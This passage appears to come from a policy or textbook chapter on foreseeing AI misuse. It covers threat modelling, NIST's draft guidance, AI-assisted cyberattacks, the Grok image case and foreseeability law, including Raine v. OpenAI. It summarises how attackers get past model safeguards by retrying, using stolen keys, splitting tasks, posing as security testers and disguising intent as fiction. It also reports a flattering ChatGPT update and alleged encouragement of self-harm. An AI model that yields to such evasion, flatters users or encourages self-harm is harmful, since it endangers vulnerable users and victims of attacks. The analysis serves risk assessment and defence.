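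A language model can write "sticky stories" about a participant's own product, which are meant to be surprising, concrete, severe, relevant and varied. In one, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the one disabled employee who depends on it, although nobody involved meant him any harm.

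The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already enthusiasts for this kind of review. Each person looked for fairness-related harms in a project of their own, first without stories and then, for a different fairness goal, with two stories. The researchers randomly assigned them either sticky stories or ordinary ones from a single simple prompt. The averages were:

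| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent, second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed, first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed, second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The difference between the two groups is large, and random assignment makes it fairly convincing, but it amounts to only about one extra harm per person. Some of the new categories may have come straight from the stories, and extra time can be a sign of confusion. Nahar and colleagues contacted 25 participants two months later, but only nine replied, too few to show whether the effect lasted.

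Some sticky stories are too dramatic to relate to, however, which makes them seem less relevant. In a separate check of 240 stories, raters using a language model judged 89% of the sticky ones relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. A sensible compromise is to open a session with one or two sticky stories to get people's attention, then use a more systematic method to build the list.

### Emotional support from a general assistant

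Suppose a company is about to launch a general assistant for writing, coding and answering questions. Its purpose statement doesn't mention loneliness or distress. Could the company foresee that people will turn to the assistant for comfort?

It could have foreseen the use itself fairly easily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Companion apps such as Replika later showed that many people wanted this kind of conversation. Varying the use would also have revealed this one. An assessor who asks when people might open the assistant will soon think of three in the morning, when their friends are asleep but the assistant is still available.

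Several of the harms were also foreseeable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of someone relying on a chatbot so heavily that it interferes with real relationships. In the workshops by Govers and colleagues, the incident search found cases of romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. Le Jeune and colleagues include a category for systems that miss signs of danger in vulnerable people or encourage self-harm.

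But the workshop teams had a large advantage, because the organisers told them that the product was a companion. A team assessing a general assistant first has to think of companionship as a possible use, and a purpose statement about writing and coding will direct its attention to other uses.

Other facts, including how common this use was, emerged only once people were using such assistants. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its Claude assistant involved emotional support, advice or companionship. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would be 290,000 a day. Anthropic also found that some long conversations began as requests for advice and gradually turned into companionship, which a test made up of single questions would never have shown.

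OpenAI also learned from use how much a small change in tone could matter. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had done well in the company's tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not fully recognised how much people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

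A good entry written before launch would have combined a firm prediction with open questions: "Lonely or distressed people will use the assistant for emotional support, often at night and over many sessions. We don't know how many will, or whether it will lead them towards or away from other people. We should test long conversations that begin with a practical request and become personal before we launch." The team could have run those tests straight away, but would have needed monitoring after launch to get the numbers.

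### Telling a useful list from a full one

This step most often fails by producing a long, unranked list. The early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues generated about 820 harms per setting. Reviewing them at one minute each would take nearly 14 hours, which few clinics or software teams will spend. A long list can also protect its writer more than the patients, because the writer can later show that whatever went wrong was listed. Research has encouraged long lists by treating the number of harms people list as a measure of success.

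A rough sort of the list is enough at this stage. Scoring every entry won't necessarily help, because raters may disagree, as they did in *Farsight*. The assessor can first merge entries that have the same remedy. For example, if receptionists might copy summaries into sick notes, insurance forms and letters to schools, the clinic needs one rule about copying summaries. Next, the assessor puts uses at the top of the list if they could cause death or lasting damage, or if somebody has an obvious reason to try them this month. The rest can wait until there is evidence for them.

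Each entry near the top should say who would do what, and why, so that somebody can check it like the rest of the risk map. For example, the practice manager could check "Receptionists copy summaries into sick notes to save time" by comparing 20 recent sick notes with the summaries. The assessor can then ask whether the clinic would do anything differently without the entry, and remove it if not.

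A team can also test its method on an older product whose real uses are now known. Someone gives the team only the description the maker published at launch and asks for the ten most important unintended uses. If the list includes most of what people really did, the team has some reason to trust the method on a new product. If it doesn't, adding another 200 entries may capture the missing uses, but the team won't know which entries they are. The product should be obscure, because a team that remembers how people used it can list those uses without relying on the method.

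## Anticipating deliberate misuse by third parties

If the clinic's software won't answer a question about drug interactions, most doctors will look up the answer elsewhere, but a thief who wants the patients' records will keep looking for a way past the software's limits. To plan for such people, assessors write a threat model, which sets out who might misuse a system, what they want, what resources they have and how they would go about it.

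### Building a threat model

An assessor can build a threat model in six steps:

1. Name the actor. "Hackers" is too vague, because a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service will behave differently.
2. State the aim. Someone who wants money will usually move on to an easier victim, but someone who wants revenge on a particular person won't.
3. List the actor's resources: skills, money, time and access. An employee's login can be worth more than years of training.
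4. Write out the route as a chain of tasks, from the first step to the harm.
5. Name the target, and anyone else the actor would harm along the way.
6. Mark the tasks where AI helps, and note how the actor would do each one without it.

Two threat models for the clinic might look like this (the details are invented):

| | A clerk | An extortion gang |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To learn about a former partner's health | To get paid for not publishing patients' records |
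| Resources | A valid login and a few minutes alone | A few hundred pounds, rented AI tools, several weeks |
| Route | Opens the record, reads the summary, uses what it reveals | Gets into the network, finds the records, copies them, demands money |
| Target | One patient | The clinic and its 9,000 patients |
| Where AI helps | Condenses ten years of notes into a page | Searches for a way in and sorts the stolen files |

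The clerk misuses the clinic's own software, while the gang uses somebody else's AI to attack the clinic. If the clinic considered only how people could misuse its own software, it would miss the gang. The developer of the AI the gang uses can predict that criminals will use it, but not which clinic they will attack.

The last step also helps show where a safeguard would do the most good. Suppose a romance fraudster works ten hours a day on ten victims, spending eight hours on messages and two on collecting and moving the money. If AI writes all the messages, the fraudster can spend all ten hours collecting and moving money, which is enough time to handle 50 victims. Bank checks on unusual transfers then matter more, because they slow the only task that still limits the fraud.

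### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) applies this approach to large general-purpose models that could threaten public safety or national security. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the companies that first develop such models. NIST recommends starting before training, when a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The developer therefore studies "proxy models", models already in use that probably have similar abilities. It collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how much they help with harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work.

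The developer then writes a list of threat profiles. Each profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model's abilities matter for each task, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state might use a model's ability to find software flaws for different purposes. NIST asks the developer to record why it thinks the list covers enough and how it will add new threats later.

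Identifying threats is the first of NIST's seven objectives. The others are to plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and publish what the developer has done. NIST admits that much of this is hard. Testers may lack an attacker's time or expertise, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.

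NIST took comments on the second version of its guidance until 15 March 2025, and the page for *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* still lists it as a draft. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the project as active as of August 2025, but no final version has followed. The draft takes its definition of a dual-use model from an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after NIST released the draft. Developers can still use the advice on threat profiles because it doesn't depend on that order.

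Several critics commented on the July 2024 first draft, and the second draft answers only some of their objections. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The distinction affects where a developer should put its effort. Chemists already know roughly how someone could misuse a tool that designs molecules, so a list of misuses written before training may cover most of the danger. A similar list for a chatbot will contain more guesses, and the developer may learn more by watching how people use the chatbot.

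NIST's second draft addresses some of the critics' concerns. It now states that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, the products people build with a model and society's defences, and it adds appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber-attacks. But it still recommends the same sequence of steps for every risk. The critics' distinction would also work better if developers applied it to individual threats, since some misuses of a general chatbot are very predictable, such as making sexual images of real people.

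Other critics thought the scope was unclear. One set of comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. They estimated that at least 180 released models were large enough to fall under NIST's definition. To fall under it, a model must also perform well at tasks that pose "a serious risk", a phrase that companies could interpret very differently. The second draft keeps this definition. Schuett and colleagues also asked for advice on monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human instruction, but the second draft's recommendations on monitoring don't mention agents.

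The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also commented on the first draft and had more success. It argued that a model's abilities depend on the tools people connect to it. NIST now recommends that testers adjust the prompts, add software around the model and train it further, so that the results come closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Why malice is harder to foresee than error

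An attacker who is stopped by a safeguard will look for a way around it, unlike a doctor whose misreading of a summary is caught by a pharmacist. Adding a safeguard therefore makes part of the threat model out of date.

The simplest way to get past a safeguard is to try again. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of harmful requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. A single attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, but an attacker whose software makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike as saying that many attackers using older, openly available models start a new session and try again.

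Attackers can also get around a ban by using somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They stole companies' digital keys to paid AI services and used one victim's key for about three weeks. The same report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to evade detection. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, the agents automatically rewrote the software until the product no longer recognised it.

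Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests makes malice harder to recognise. Suppose a clerk asks the clinic's software for a list of patients who take strong painkillers. The next day she asks which patients live alone, and the day after that which ones have hospital appointments this week. Each list has a routine medical use, but a burglar could combine them to work out which homes contain drugs and when they will be empty. A filter that examined one request at a time would have no basis for stopping any of them. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers divided their work into small tasks and told the model that it was helping with a legitimate security test.

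A provider can look for patterns across an account's history, but some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that is now in public beta. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. The system should help with cases like the clerk's, but it can't help much if an attacker sends each part of the task to a different company's model.

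Attackers also combine products that are fairly harmless separately. One company might sell security-testing software, another might publish a free language model, and a third might rent out computers. All three have honest customers, and a threat model for any one of the products could rate the danger as low. An assessor should therefore ask both what the product can do alone and what it would add to the tools attackers already have.

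Finally, attackers share what works. Copying a method for getting past a safeguard takes very little skill, even if finding it may have taken rare skill. Anthropic reports that the approach it saw in the November 2025 campaign, in which AI carries out most stages of an attack, has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Free software now does much of what the group behind that campaign had to build for itself. So the "resources" line in a threat model should describe someone with average skills and access to other people's best methods.

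An assessor can plan for some of this by explaining each chosen safeguard to a colleague who plays the attacker, then asking what they would do next. They repeat this until the attacker's best remaining option would take more time, money or effort than the aim is worth. NIST similarly recommends giving testers at least as much information about a model as an attacker would have, and making their task easier if they have less time or money than a real attacker. Even so, a few colleagues in a meeting will think of fewer responses than thousands of attackers will over a year.

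### What forecasters predicted and what happened

In May 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast early enough to compare with events. The agency expected attackers to use AI mostly to improve existing techniques. It thought skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and on security-testing tools, then offer the results as a service to less skilled people. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

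In November 2026 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported on attacks since September. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a language model plan and carry out a break-in (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks were designed for authorised security tests, but the attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access that resellers had obtained illegally.

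The table compares these attacks with other prominent cases:

| Case | Who misused what | Known harm | Earlier written prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | One criminal, using Anthropic's coding agent | Data theft from at least 17 organisations | The NCSC expected AI to help attackers get in and process stolen data |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, using the same agent | About 30 targets and a few successful break-ins | The NCSC expected automation, but less of it |
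| Espionage, reported September 2026 | A Russian-speaking group, using Claude | More than 20 targets; over 300,000 identity records stolen from one of them | The NCSC expected attackers to automate changes to malicious software |
| Extortion, reported September 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, using Claude | Data from about 200 organisations in one breach and thousands in another | The NCSC expected more criminal use of AI, without naming this route |
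| Attacks since September 2026 | Criminals and state-backed groups, using security-testing software | Outages and break-ins; no count of victims | The NCSC predicted this closely |
| Sexualised images, from late December 2025 | Users of the social network X, using the chatbot Grok | About 3 million images in 11 days, by one estimate | NIST named this kind of misuse in January 2025 |

Adding up the harm column would be a mistake, because stolen records and injured people are different kinds of harm, and many of the organisations on a target list may have kept the attackers out. At one airline, the ShinyHunters affiliates reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but that figure doesn't show how many passengers lost anything.

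The true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can show. Anthropic can observe misuse only on its own services, and it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that AI often leaves no trace in the records investigators examine after an attack. In one case, Sophos could prove the attacker had used AI only because the attacker's software was still on a device.

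The NCSC was right about the general methods but less accurate about how much skill attackers would need, as it had expected skilled people to remain closely involved in advanced attacks. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to find one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Anthropic also found individuals running campaigns against several victims at once, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

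This doesn't prove the forecast wrong. "Unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35% on the British government's probability scale, and the attack in Argentina may not count as "advanced" because the flaw was of a common type. A forecast of something countable would be easier to check. For example, the NCSC could have predicted how many attacks by the end of 2026 would go from target to stolen data without a person making any decisions.

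Forecasters also did better at predicting kinds of attack than particular routes. Anyone following the war in Ukraine could have guessed that Russian spies would target Ukrainian officials and drone makers. But the Russian-speaking group reached some of them by breaking into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. A Wi-Fi company's threat model might have listed guests stealing each other's passwords, but would have been much less likely to list foreign spies looking for drone designs.

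### The Grok images

Misusing Grok took no technical skill. Its developer, xAI, had built the chatbot into X, where users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to edit it. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the resulting pictures were of children. Grok posted the pictures publicly, where the women, their friends and their employers could see them.

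The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based its estimate of three million sexualised images on a sample of 20,000. It estimated that about 23,000 of these three million appeared to show children. The figures count images, so they don't show how many real people the users targeted.

This misuse was highly predictable. NIST's January 2025 draft listed nonconsensual sexual images of real people as a harm that was already happening. Campaign groups warned in an August 2025 letter that xAI was close to releasing a flood of such images. After the scandal began, xAI first limited image editing on X to paying users. In mid-January 2026, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothes. xAI could have made that change before anybody was harmed, so more foresight would have added little.

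Deployment on X made a familiar misuse much worse. People had used "nudify" apps for years, but those required them to find an app, upload a photograph and decide whom to show. On X, the request and the picture both appeared under the targeted woman's own post. Each successful request also showed other users that the method worked, so the product itself spread the misuse. A threat model that covered only a man using an image generator in private would have identified the right actor and aim but badly underestimated the number of victims.

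### Old crimes and new routes

These cases bear on a wider disagreement about whether assessors can foresee most misuse. One position is that AI mostly makes old crimes easier to commit, so a good list of old crimes will cover nearly all misuse. In support of this, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited this autumn were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, likewise said AI had not invented new ways to attack, and blamed old vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also judged AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

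The opposing position is that new abilities open routes that nobody has listed. Security teams often classify attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compared the catalogue with the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next.

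Counting an attacker's techniques could mislead an assessor about risk. The attackers in the November 2025 espionage campaign used 30 catalogued techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers, but Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score. The count also varies little with skill. The least skilled attackers averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Over the year, the share of attackers whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic designed the ratings and selected accounts with enough detail to study, so the rise may differ among attackers in general.

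A more recent result supports this position more directly. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaw. The testers therefore couldn't have listed the way through in advance. However, this was a test, and the attacks the NCSC had described a week earlier all relied on known weaknesses.

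For now, the first position, that AI makes old crimes cheaper, describes the recorded cases better. This is only partly reassuring, because a lower cost changes who is worth attacking. Suppose a break-in takes £4,000 of skilled labour and one victim in ten pays. The attackers need more than £40,000 from each victim who pays, so they have no reason to attack a clinic that could find only £5,000. If AI cuts the cost of a break-in to £40, anything over £400 makes a profit. The clinic may have been right to leave extortion gangs off its list in 2024 and wrong to do so now, even though the gangs haven't invented any new methods.

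Assessors should therefore revise the "resources" line more often than the list of crimes. They can do so when someone publishes a new attack tool, a capable model becomes much cheaper, or a threat report describes a victim of similar size. NIST likewise recommends updating the list as research reveals new misuse.

To cover routes that nobody has listed, an assessor can start from the harm. The clinic doesn't know how a gang might get in, but it knows that the gang would have to copy thousands of records. If no account can open more than 60 records an hour without a manager's approval, copying all 9,000 through one account would take more than six days, however the gang had obtained the login. The limit wouldn't stop the clerk, who needs only one record, or a gang that copied the database directly. The clinic would need a log of who opens which record to deal with the clerk, and separate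 protection for the database.

Most of this evidence comes from computer crime, where forecasters can draw on thousands of past attacks. Very few attacks have used biological weapons, so success in forecasting data theft is weak evidence that anyone could list the ways a model might help with a biological attack. A developer also can't safely wait for the first case before correcting its list, which is a reason to test for dangerous biological abilities even when nobody can describe a likely attacker.

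## Deciding which misuse counts as foreseeable

The clinic could keep adding misuses to its list indefinitely. A visitor might photograph a summary over a doctor's shoulder, or a receptionist might ask the software for rude poems about the patients. The assessor needs a principled reason to stop somewhere. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have, and most of their answers depend on what counts as "foreseeable".

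Almost anything is foreseeable in the sense that somebody could imagine it. Legal tests therefore add a word such as "reasonably", which limits them to what a careful company would plan for. Companies use some of these tests to work out what to consider before they sell a product, and courts use others to help decide who pays after somebody gets hurt.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition covers use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems" (*Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). It requires neither malice nor harm, so it could cover the doctor who runs the clinic's software on children's notes, the clerk who looks up a former partner, and even the nurse who harmlessly drafts a rota. It also covers combinations of products, such as another company's AI agent that books appointments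 from the summaries. But the Act doesn't specify how likely the behaviour must be.

Article 9's duty to address reasonably foreseeable misuse applies only to providers of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, these providers must identify the risks of the intended use, estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any other risks that emerge after launch. They must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control any that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

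The drafting leaves some room for argument about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. The clause requiring them to adopt safeguards mentions only the risks of intended use, but a later clause requires them to reduce all the risks they have evaluated, including those from misuse. The later clause fits the rules as a whole better, because there would be little point in estimating a risk that nobody had to reduce. The testing rules also focus on the intended purpose, so a provider that tests for misuse may be doing more than the minimum.

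Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by providing technical information. The clerk's snooping counts because an access log might deter him. The theft of a printed summary from a doctor's car probably falls outside the article, because the software's supplier could have done very little about it.

*Recital 65* adds that the instructions for use should cover foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, but that providers need not give the system extra training to address it. Article 9 still puts design before warnings, so a supplier can't just write "not for use on children" when it could block records with a recent date of birth without training anything.

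These duties don't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 9 and 25, along with other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without these duties until it significantly changes the design. A CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 might therefore go years without an Article 9 assessment.

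Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The ban also covers products meant for something else if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must also allow for users who get round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". Presumably that includes rewording a request but not retraining a downloaded model on thousands of new pictures. This limit is more useful to an assessor than the word "reasonably" because testers can try the easy methods and see whether they work.

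### When a customer changes the purpose

In the earlier case, a customer turned a letter-drafting assistant into a tool for sorting CVs. If that customer is a recruitment firm, Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system, so it would have to do the Article 9 work itself, including foreseeing how its own recruiters might misuse the tool. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists two other ways to take on a provider's duties, putting one's own name on a high-risk system and substantially modifying one.

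The assistant's original maker is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it normally has to help the recruitment firm by sharing technical documents, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exemption is fair to a maker that doesn't want the business, but it could leave the firm trying to foresee the failures of a model it knows almost nothing about. The firm would do better to choose a product whose maker permits the use.

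Article 9 also doesn't require the maker of the letter-writing assistant to consider that recruiters might do this, however common it becomes, because the assistant isn't a high-risk system when the maker sells it. The Commission's draft guidelines on intended purpose would narrow this gap where the maker's marketing encourages the use. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on how responsibilities pass between companies.

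### Medical devices and the new European liability rules

Makers of medical devices have worked with a similar test for years. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". According to its notes, this includes the behaviour of professionals and lay people, and the misuse can be deliberate. The manufacturer must document such misuse, look for the hazards it creates, and check its conclusions against what happens after sale.

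"Readily predictable" suggests a shorter list of misuses than "reasonably foreseeable", and the standard makes it clearer how to draw one up. For example, a manufacturer can watch nurses use a prototype on a simulated ward. If several of them tape over a loud alarm, the manufacturer can readily predict that others will too. A quieter alarm would then be a better remedy than a warning against tape, because the standard, like Article 9, ranks safer design above instructions.

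The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it was defective. According to the directive's recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

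Under the directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault and a defect together caused the damage. But if a hacker exploited a defect, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although it can try to recover money from the hacker. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a job because a tool misread her CV.

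### Misuse and crime in American law

In an American negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the clerk's snooping will cause £100,000 of harm, an expected loss of £1,000. The formula would justify an access log that costs £200 a year, but not a guard who costs £25,000. Courts seldom have numbers this precise, but the formula explains why a company needn't prevent every misuse it can foresee.

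Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. In California, a manufacturer can be liable when its product proves unsafe during a reasonably foreseeable misuse. The state's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence only if the manufacturer shows that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Few ordinary mistakes would meet that test, though a jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the blame.

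Victims of somebody else's crime often have a harder case. American law generally imposes no duty to protect one person from another without a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. In *Wiener v. Southcoast Childcare Centers* (2004), a man deliberately drove through a nursery's fence and killed two children. Another vehicle had earlier gone through the same fence by accident. California's Supreme Court held that the accident did not make a deliberate attack foreseeable, even though a stronger fence might have stopped both. An assessor who follows the law alone could leave out a crime that a cheap safeguard would prevent.

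AI companies face similar arguments. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge in another case observed that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about. Knowing that some users may harm themselves is different from knowing that some may attack others.

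A misuse is much harder to call unforeseeable once somebody has reported it. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. The order is temporary, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), and doesn't decide whether OpenAI owes her compensation. But from then on, the company knew who the user was and whom he was accused of harassing, and it had a simple way to act.

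### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, their complaint alleges that he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and that it later encouraged him to harm himself.

OpenAI's reply of November 2025 listed "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of Adam Raine's death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company argued Adam had broken its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards. The company also denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s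 Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents argue that ChatGPT's design made the harm foreseeable and that the lack of effective safeguards was a defect. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

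The claim that this use was unforeseeable looks weak. Companies rarely forbid uses they have never thought of, and OpenAI is unlikely to have built a chatbot that directs people to crisis support unless it expected some users to be in crisis. If breaking the terms of use were enough to make a use count as unforeseeable, a company could make any harmful use unforeseeable by banning it.

OpenAI's other arguments are stronger. A company can foresee a misuse, take reasonable care and still fail to prevent it, and the 100 messages are evidence of some care. But they also suggest that the system detected signs of danger 100 times, so a jury may ask why the conversations continued. Adam also disguised his messages by pretending they were about a fictional character. A model has little evidence of danger from a single message like that, but OpenAI could have examined the pattern over months.

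The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the strict-liability claims could fail, but the negligence claims could continue. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. However, Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that a federal judge in Florida treated the companion app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The EU's new directive avoids this dispute by naming software as a product.

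*Raine* is still open. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI for joint handling, and the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* in that proceeding. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the families' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families were still litigating on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. OpenAI also faces newer suits, including eight that state attorneys general announced on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

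### A broad test or a narrow one

If courts treated every misuse a clever person could imagine as foreseeable, developers would be responsible for almost anything their customers did, and some would respond by refusing many honest requests. A critic in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* objects to making creators liable for harm done by only a tiny fraction of their audience. This objection is persuasive for a novelist, who has no idea who is reading, but less so for a company that keeps a record of each user's conversations.

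Hindsight makes a broad foreseeability test even broader. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should take extra precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Jurors in an AI case will likewise know which misuse occurred, while the developer had to pick it out from hundreds of possible misuses.

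A broad test may also reward companies for not looking for risks. Suppose one company writes before launch that lonely or distressed people will use its assistant at night, and a competitor writes nothing. If a user of each product dies, the first company's note could become the best evidence for the family suing it. The competitor gains less from its silence if the court considers what a careful company would have known, as negligence law usually does. But jurors may still be angrier with a company that knew about a danger than with one that never checked.

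A narrow test, however, leaves victims to bear harm that they often could have done nothing to prevent. The women in the Grok pictures had only posted photographs of themselves. Victims also can't count on companies to volunteer a remedy. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable company to blame did not reliably lead to more accountability. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since the database began recording official responses had one. The database relies on news reports, so it may miss private settlements.

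Two changes could reduce the damage from either kind of test. First, courts could ask whether a company should have foreseen the general kind of misuse, not the exact route. Forecasters are better suited to that standard, since the NCSC predicted kinds of attack much better than particular routes. Second, lawmakers could protect companies that search honestly for possible misuses. American courts already restrict the use of later repairs as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A similar rule could keep a misuse list out of evidence if the company acted on what it found. Protecting every list would go too far, because it would hide the records of companies that knew about a danger and ignored it.

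### The cheapest preventer

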